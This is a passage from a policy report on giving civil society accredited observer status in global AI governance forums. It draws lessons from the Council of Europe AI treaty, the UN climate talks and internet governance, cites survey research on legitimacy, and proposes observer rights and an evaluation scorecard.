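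The five coalitions that wrote the Global Network Initiative read-out in July seem to have had more success with another request, that governments support technical, institutional and human rights capacity as well as access to AI. The Co-Chairs wrote in the summary's first area of convergence that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". But many governments had called for the same thing in their statements, so the coalitions may have had no effect on the wording.

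Readers can therefore compare a submission with the four areas of convergence, but they can't establish whether it had influence, because the Co-Chairs do not name the contributors behind each idea in those areas or explain why other ideas are missing. The summary is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation, so even if the Co-Chairs had written only about the submissions, they would have had to cover more than 80 per page. Aneja and Gupta also found it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions they collected.

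### How the Council of Europe moved its drafting

Observers can lose most of their influence without losing their status. This happened during negotiations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on a treaty about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Civil society groups had observer status on the committee and could comment at its plenary meetings. Three non-members of the organisation, the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part.

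In January 2023 the committee handed the drafting to a smaller group open only to states that might join the treaty and to the European Union. Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the change to avoid revealing its negotiating positions to people outside government. Civil society observers could still attend the plenary and comment there on the group's drafts.

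The groups protested that this shut them out while governments were deciding the wording. They also thought it did not fit the Council of Europe's tradition of involving civil society. By the time they could comment in the plenary, states had already made their compromises, and a government that had given something up to get a clause would be reluctant to reopen it.

The text became weaker on two points that mattered a great deal to these groups. A draft the committee published in early 2023 covered AI systems whether public bodies or private companies were responsible for them. The final treaty, which governments adopted in May 2024, fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The draft excluded only national defence, while the treaty lets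 states leave out activities that protect their national security interests.

Civil society organisations expected these changes. The committee published further drafts in 2023, and in early 2024 dozens of organisations and academics signed an open letter asking negotiators not to exempt companies or national security. They did not get what they asked for on either point.

The evidence doesn't show that closing the room to observers weakened the text. The United States wanted freedom to treat companies differently, and other governments wanted its signature. They might have made the same bargain with 20 campaigners watching, since observers had no vote and could not have stopped it.

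Observers did lose the chance to hear which government wanted each exemption and what it might accept instead. A group that knew its own government was wavering on national security could have taken the matter to parliament within a week. Journalists reported some of the positions anyway, so confidentiality was less effective against people with sources in the room.

Some campaigners still support the finished treaty. The coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative read-out list it among the frameworks they want global AI governance to converge on. A closed drafting process can produce a text that civil society groups find useful, even if they would have preferred a stronger one.

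### Closed rooms or observers?

Governments have a good argument for some confidentiality. Bargaining depends on offers that a delegate can withdraw. Suppose a government is willing to accept outside tests of its companies' models if a rival government does the same. If the offer becomes public and the rival refuses, the first government has annoyed its own industry and gained nothing. To avoid that risk, it may decide not to make the offer, which would leave the public worse off than if the talks had been closed.

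Closed meetings can also protect weaker governments. A small state that depends on a large one for investment may find it easier to oppose its patron if no one will report what was said.

But a closed room often keeps out only those whom no government has invited, while these arguments assume that it keeps out everyone with an interest in the result. Company employees can sit in as members of a national delegation, and executives at New Delhi joined the leaders' day that civil society could not attend. A developer's lawyer could therefore hear an offer that a union's lawyer does not.

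Observers can also improve the text. Few foreign ministries employ anyone who knows how a model might behave differently once it detects a test, or how a welfare office uses a risk score. An observer who hears a delegate misunderstand one of these things can correct it the same afternoon. Ann Harrison, speaking for environmental organisations in Bonn, defended access as a right. In the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice statement, she argued that freedom of expression includes the right to receive information, and "that requires presence in the rooms". Her argument is less convincing as a claim to every room, since few people think freedom of expression entitles them to attend cabinet meetings.

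Governments mainly need to keep secret who offered what. They have much less reason to hide the text, which they will eventually ask the public to accept. An AI forum could therefore keep conversations confidential and publish drafts. For some meetings it could also use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may report what someone said but not who said it. The Global Network Initiative's meeting in Geneva used the rule for its group discussions. The rule would be harder to enforce in a negotiation, where an observer could do serious damage by naming a government, but the forum could withdraw the badge of anyone who broke it.

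### A minimum set of rights

Accreditation would be worth the trouble of applying if it came with at least these rights:

- **A seat at the start and the end.** Each constituency gets one seat at the first and last meetings of any negotiation over wording. Chairs may close the meetings in between, but must announce that they have done so and give a reason.
- **Every official draft.** Observers receive each new version when the chairs send it to governments, and at least a week before the last chance to comment on a full draft.
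- **A chance to speak before the bargain.** Constituencies speak after governments have seen a draft and before they settle it.
- **Published proposals.** The secretariat posts observers' suggested wording next to the clause it would change, so that a delegate can find it without searching through 1,500 documents.
- **A reasoned reply.** The chairs publish a list of the main proposals, say whether the text reflects each one, and explain why if it does not.

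The reply would be the most unusual of these, and governments will say that it is impractical. It would be if every submission needed its own letter, but most submissions repeat one another, so officials could probably group 1,500 of them into 50 or so proposals and answer each in a few sentences. US agencies already have to respond to significant public comments when they make regulations, and they sometimes receive far more than 1,500. Chairs might give bland answers, such as that a proposal "did not attract consensus", but a group would still learn that its proposal had been considered and lacked support.

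Observers also need protection if they use these rights to criticise a powerful government, because campaigners who expect to be detained at the airport are unlikely to use their right to speak. Environmental groups have asked the UNFCCC to appoint someone to monitor intimidation and reprisals, and an AI forum should have such a monitor from the start.

None of the five rights lets an observer delay a decision, which should make them easier for governments to accept. If governments will grant only two, civil society should ask for the right to see drafts and the right to a reply. Observers can use both without travelling or getting a place in the hall, and the Co-Chairs of the New York Dialogue could offer them in their consultations on common understandings without waiting for the General Assembly to create an accreditation system.

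## Judging whether legitimacy and accountability improve

Supporters of participation often predict large effects from it. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, for instance, warns in its executive summary that AI governance "will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash" unless the people AI affects help to shape it. The case for accredited observers rests on four such predictions: the public will accept a forum's decisions more readily, its procedures will be fairer, its decisions will be better, and governments and companies will have to answer for what they do. Some of these predictions have much better evidence than others.

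### Would the public accept decisions more readily?

The most direct evidence comes from climate politics. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer examined whether the public gives more support to international bodies that involve civil society. They ran survey experiments with a large international sample recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, Gampfer (2013) summarised three of these experiments.

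In one experiment, participants chose a five-person national delegation to the next COP from a pool of officials and civil society representatives. Most picked two or three of each. Reminding some participants that negotiations should be transparent and representative, and others that they should be effective, did not affect their choices. People seemed to want civil society on the delegation without having a particular reason.

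In another study, some participants saw a delegation made up only of officials. The rest saw one that also had representatives of an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be.

In the third experiment, participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that civil society would either lose or gain places on it from the following year. Ratings fell sharply when civil society was about to leave and rose substantially when it was about to join.

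People therefore seem to react much more to a change than to an arrangement they have nothing to compare with. If an AI forum announced an accreditation system, public approval might rise briefly and then fade, but a later government that tried to abolish the system could face public disapproval. The study's design may exaggerate the effect, though, because someone who rates the same delegation with and without civil society can easily guess what the researchers are interested in.

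*Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?* (Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison with 932 people in China. Including civil society organisations rather than excluding them raised ratings of transparency by 14 per cent and of representation by 24 per cent. Participants welcomed all kinds of civil society organisation except business groups, but most did not prefer them to government agencies. Few such organisations in China are independent of the government, so participants may not have had independent groups like Amnesty International in mind.

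Observer accreditation also gives civil society less access than the arrangement Gampfer's participants rated, which put civil society representatives inside a national delegation. Those representatives can attend closed meetings, but observers usually cannot.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) used better samples but a less relevant treatment. It surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Most respondents read one sentence about an international organisation, for example that it holds its meetings in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything.

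The sentence about public meetings raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points across the UN's work on security and climate change and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) work on the economy. Five other sentences, on subjects such as efficient decisions and an equal say for members, raised it by between 0.26 and 0.53 points. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that the largest of these seemingly small gains is similar to the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. For climate governance alone, none of the six effects was statistically significant, possibly because the sample for each subject was smaller. Still, the result offers little support for expecting the climate model to win over the public, and the sentence about public meetings did not test the effect of giving a rights group a seat.

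Letting organisations into a forum may not improve their opinion of it. *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?* (Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2015) found no such improvement in a large survey of organisations with varying levels of involvement in international bodies. GlocalClim (2021), a research project on climate governance, surveyed 272 non-state actors from 59 countries around the time of COP26. Businesses and researchers tended to find the UN climate system more just and trustworthy than environmental groups, Indigenous peoples, young people and women did. *Non-state actor perceptions of legitimacy and meaningful participation in international climate governance* (2025) reports no general crisis of legitimacy in 2021 and 2022 among non-state actors that already had access to the talks, but significant disappointment with their opportunities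 to take part.

Disappointed observers can lower public acceptance too. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) describes an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries, in which statements by national governments and civil society organisations affected opinions of international organisations more than the international organisations' own statements did. A forum that admits a critic therefore gives a persuasive person better information to criticise it with. If the critic accurately reports that governments spent two days avoiding a decision, public acceptance may fall, and it should, so acceptance is a poor measure of success unless the forum deserves it.

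Recent surveys on AI governance have not tested the role of civil society. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with randomly varied features. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation than if it put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control, and for international over national regulation, were about a quarter as strong. Chinese respondents, however, preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

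Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a similar experiment in 2024 with 45,135 people in six countries, described in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. People preferred agreements that included many countries, had some means of enforcement and came from the UN. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans favoured multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to oversee AI, but also rated American dominance of the technology as very important.

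These results suggest that a universal UN forum starts with some goodwill, but not that accredited observers would add to it. The climate findings might transfer to AI, since the treatments don't depend on climate science. However, many people have heard of the COPs and very few have heard of the Global Dialogue, so most have no basis for approving of who attends it. People may also want different things from outsiders when the subject is technical. Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack, in *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions*, argue that public support for including outsiders depends on what people expect outsiders to contribute, such as expertise or representation. Researchers could test much of this cheaply by adding one line about civil society to the proposals that Lundgren and Tallberg used.

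### Would procedures be fairer?

A published admission rule that applies to every applicant is almost by definition fairer than a guest list chosen by the host. But organisations with equal rights may not get equal chances to use them. Taggart and Haug (2024), in *De jure and de facto inclusivity in global governance*, distinguish between formal inclusion and inclusion in practice, and the climate talks do much better on the first.

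According to *Climate Policy*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, research shows that the growing number of non-state participants at COPs has reduced the quality of their participation and their chances to interact with negotiators. Sharman argues that larger crowds increase competition for influence, which puts marginalised groups at a disadvantage. Admitting more organisations can therefore make a forum less fair to the weakest of them, even if its rules stay the same.

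An evaluator could test this by following two organisations with the same status. Suppose a London charity with 40 staff and the four-person group in Nairobi both hold observer status at an AI forum. If the charity regularly sees drafts three days earlier because it knows a delegate, the procedure is unfair in practice. The forum could fix this by publishing the drafts, which would cost it almost nothing. If the charity does better because it has ten times as many people to read them, a fair procedure can't remove much of that advantage.

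Fairness may also affect whether participants think a forum is worth supporting. *From collaboration to contestation?* (Backstrand, Kuyper and Nasiritousi, 2021) argues that procedural rules shape whether participants expect an institution to be effective. If so, observers who think speaking slots were allocated unfairly may also lose faith in the forum's policies.

### Would decisions be better?

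Observers have affected climate texts mainly by supplying ideas and wording to governments that already wanted them. In 1994, for example, lawyers from FIELD, a London charity, helped the small island states draft a protocol under which rich countries would have cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted three years later, required cuts averaging only about 5 per cent by 2012. Observers have had clearer success in changing the process, and Sharman notes that the UNFCCC has created constituencies and agenda items for groups that climate change affects severely. Böhmelt and Betzold found that states tend to make stronger environmental commitments when more environmental groups take part. But governments that want a strong agreement may also be the ones that welcome campaigners. It is very hard to show that any emissions target would have been weaker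 without observers.

Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* cites that finding and covers a wider range of bodies, counting the decisions that 15 bodies in eight global organisations, such as the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization (WTO), adopted between 1975 and 2017. The sample did not include the climate convention. Ten more outside organisations were associated with about 4 per cent more decisions in bodies where they could speak, and about 2 per cent fewer where they could only watch. The benefit of adding organisations shrank as their number grew and disappeared at around 365.

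The finding on speaking fits common sense, since a forestry expert who has to stay silent can't correct a mistake. But it is fragile, because the advantage of speaking over watching reversed in the strictest version of Vikberg's analysis when he left out the WTO's Ministerial Conference. He attributes this to the small number of bodies with silent observers left in the data. The turning point of 365 depends on the same conference, because no other body in the sample had that many participants.

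Counting decisions also reveals little about their quality. Three vague resolutions count for more than one good treaty, and a bad proposal that observers helped to stop counts as a loss. At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, campaigners backed developing countries resisting a trade deal, and the talks collapsed, which many of the campaigners considered a victory.

The study gives an AI forum a modest reason to let observers speak before it admits thousands of them. The first Global Dialogue already drew so many outside organisations that Vikberg's data provide little evidence about a forum of its size.

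### Would governments and companies have to answer?

Observers hold governments to account mostly by telling people at home what their delegates say. For example, a minister might promise her parliament that she supports independent testing of powerful AI models while her delegate in New York argues against it. An observer who hears the delegate can tell an opposition politician the same evening, and the minister will have to explain the contradiction. If the politician and the voters don't care, the report will embarrass the minister briefly but have no other effect.

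Climate Action Network regularly gives a mock "Fossil of the Day" award to countries that it accuses of obstructing the UN climate talks. The only penalty is shame, which works best on governments with a free press and voters who care about the climate, and puts little pressure on governments that jail their critics.

Courts can impose much heavier penalties. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, had brought the case, and the judges relied partly on what governments had acknowledged in decisions at the climate talks. Urgenda could read those decisions without observer accreditation, but it needed a clear public text and a court willing to use it. AI governance has few such texts. For example, the areas of convergence in the summary of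 the first Global Dialogue would be of very little use to a lawyer.

Companies are harder to hold to account in this way than governments. A government that negotiates a text has accepted it and will probably send someone back the following year, whereas an AI developer has accepted nothing at the forum and can stay away if the questions become unpleasant. A developer has no voters, and its customers are unlikely to hear that its lobbyist misled a diplomat. Regulators, courts, investors and large customers can hurt it, but few of them follow UN meetings.

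Observers can still press the company's home government to regulate it. That route is long, and it fails if the home government largely stays away, as the United States did in Geneva.

An AI forum could make companies slightly more accountable by attaching conditions to access. A developer that wanted to give evidence at hearings would have to publish specific promises, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, and report on them each year. If it failed to report, it would lose its place at the next hearing. This would put pressure on companies that value their standing with the forum, but not on those that prefer to lobby ministers directly.

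### To whom do observers answer?

Union members can vote out a leader who misrepresents them. The director of a grant-funded rights group answers mainly to a board and a few foundations, and the people he speaks for usually can't remove him. Sharman reports the criticism that many NGOs lack participation, transparency and accountability in their own decisions. Their mandates and donors may also make them less open to persuasion than good deliberation requires.

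She contrasts them with "affected persons organisations", in which people represent themselves more directly. In AI, a collective of data labellers would be an example. Such groups have a stronger claim to speak for their members, but they often have no spare staff to follow a negotiation. A large rights group could lend them an office and a researcher, provided it didn't also write their statements.

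Observers have no vote, so requiring them to hold elections would be excessive. A forum could reasonably ask each one to publish who funds it, who sits on its board, and how it decided on the position it is presenting. Focal points should also show their members how they divided seats and speaking time.

### Objections to accrediting observers

Critics argue that participation is often symbolic, and the third climate experiment partly supports them. Ratings rose when civil society joined a delegation, even though participants had no information about whether it would influence anyone. A government could therefore gain some approval by adding a few civil society members to its delegation without changing its policy. Accredited observers can expose this if they have rights that others can check, such as a right to a reply. They can also walk out together, which would hurt the forum more than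 admitting them had helped it. But a walkout is difficult to organise because each group fears that its rivals will stay. The critics are largely right unless the chairs have a duty to answer proposals.

Observers may also slow down talks that already lag behind the technology. Vikberg cites Rasmussen and Toshkov, who found that consulting outsiders delayed legislation in the European Union. But even with very little outside input, governments took about seven months in 2025 to agree on the terms of the Global Dialogue. Comment periods with fixed deadlines would add little to that. In an emergency, governments could act first and take comments afterwards.

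A more serious risk is that governments will leave for smaller, closed forums. At the Council of Europe, they moved the drafting of the AI treaty to a group without observers. The G7 or a private meeting between two large powers would also let them exclude observers. Data on 178 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2011 are somewhat reassuring, since countries were more likely to ratify treaties that gave outside organisations greater access to meetings. But this may be because governments are more open about treaties that threaten them less.

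The risk is greatest where AI involves national security. The United States and China would probably discuss dangerous capabilities in private even if the Global Dialogue excluded civil society. Observers could still use the wider forum to ask what the two governments had agreed. The Dialogue should first open its consultations to observers on subjects such as access to AI and public services, where fewer governments have a reason to leave.

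Well-funded organisations from rich countries also tend to dominate observer systems. According to Sharman, critics accuse the large environmental groups of favouring mainstream ideas and overlooking minorities severely affected by climate policy. Accreditation could make this worse in AI, because the first organisations to apply would keep their status indefinitely and learn how the system works before others arrived. Invitations and open registration have the same bias, though, since both favour people who know the organisers or can afford a flight. Travel money and reserved places would reduce this bias, but an organisation with four staff would still have less influence than one with a hundred.

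### The Internet Governance Forum as a rival model

Many campaigners for open AI governance use internet governance as their model rather than the climate talks. The UN has held the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) every year since 2006, and in December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent. Anyone can register, including companies and individuals. An advisory group with members from government, business, civil society and the technical community plans the programme. Participants discuss policy but don't negotiate a text.

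NETmundial showed that officials, companies, campaigners and engineers can write a statement of principles together. Brazil hosted the meeting in São Paulo in April 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Each group queued at its own microphone, and the groups took turns commenting on a draft. In two days they agreed on the statement by "rough consensus", which means that a few objections can't block a text with broad support. Russia was among the governments that objected. Many civil society groups were also disappointed, partly because the statement left net neutrality, the rule that network operators treat all traffic equally, for later discussion. A second meeting in 2024 produced guidelines for running similar processes.

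| | Open internet forums | Climate-style constituencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Almost anyone who registers | Non-profit organisations that the COP has admitted |
| How companies attend | Under their own names | Through trade associations or as guests of governments |
| Who decides on a text | Everyone, by rough consensus, at NETmundial; the IGF negotiates none | Governments |
| What the text can do | Set principles that governments may ignore | Create duties, if governments agree |
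| How groups share scarce seats | The organisers decide | Focal points propose names |

The open model, used by the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), is better for discussion. A data labeller without a union or an engineer who has just left an AI company could register. Companies also attend under their own names, so a campaigner can question a developer's representative directly, without having to work out whom a trade association delegate or a ministry's guest really represents.

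Giving all participants equal standing, as NETmundial did, works less well than constituencies when a text has consequences. Governments accepted rough consensus at NETmundial because the principles bound nobody, but they would not let a company or a charity help decide whether they have to shut down a dangerous model. Equal speaking rights also favour whoever can send the most people. A cloud company can afford to send a specialist to every session, unlike a benefit claimants' group. Constituencies at least reserve some speaking time for the weaker group.

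Some of the most useful practices in internet governance take place before delegates leave home. Global Partners Digital (2025) points to Brazil's CGI.br, a permanent committee of officials and outsiders that has shaped the country's internet policy since 2003, and to a British group that has included civil society and industry for over a decade. An AI negotiator who had met such a committee every month would know the objections before the talks began. Only some countries have such arrangements, however, and a government hostile to its critics won't set one up. Accreditation is most valuable to groups from countries with such governments.

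### A scorecard for the New York Dialogue

The Global Dialogue in May 2027 will probably take place without accredited observers, so it can provide a baseline but not a test of whether accreditation works. An evaluator could apply six measures to the New York session and its consultations, then repeat them if the General Assembly later adopts an accreditation system. If the New York session did well on most of the measures, there would be less reason to adopt one.

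| Indicator | Data source | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance | A survey experiment in at least three countries that describes the Dialogue with and without its civil society participants | Mentioning them raises confidence by less than 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Balanced attendance | UN participant figures by region and type of organisation | The UN publishes no separate figure for civil society, or African groups make up less than a tenth of it |
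| Access to drafts | Dates on which governments and outsiders received each draft of the common understandings | Outsiders have less than seven working days before the last chance to comment |
| Influence on the text | Fifty civil society proposals, drawn at random and compared with successive drafts and government statements | No proposal leads to a change that governments had not already suggested |
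| Reasoned replies | The Co-Chairs' summary and any published responses to the same 50 proposals | Fewer than half receive an answer with a reason |
| Promises kept or explained | Ten promises by governments and ten by companies from the 2026 session, checked against recordings and public records | Fewer than half of either group report publicly on what they did |

The survey needs large groups. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, about 820 people read each sentence, which was too few to detect a clear effect for climate governance. A team that can afford 2,000 people per group would have a much better chance of detecting a small effect.

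The other limits are judgements. The seven working days come from 32 organisations' request for background documents before the first session, and a tenth is slightly below the African share of observer organisations at COP30. The evaluator should publish the limits and choose the 20 promises before May, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. If companies have made fewer than ten specific promises, the evaluator should record that too.

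The evaluator can check attendance soon after the session, but can't measure influence and replies until the Co-Chairs' summary and the final common understandings are available. If the Co-Chairs keep the drafts private, the evaluator should record a failure on access instead of leaving the line blank, and mark influence as impossible to judge. A university team would be better for this work than the civil society coalitions, which would be grading a forum in which they want more seats.
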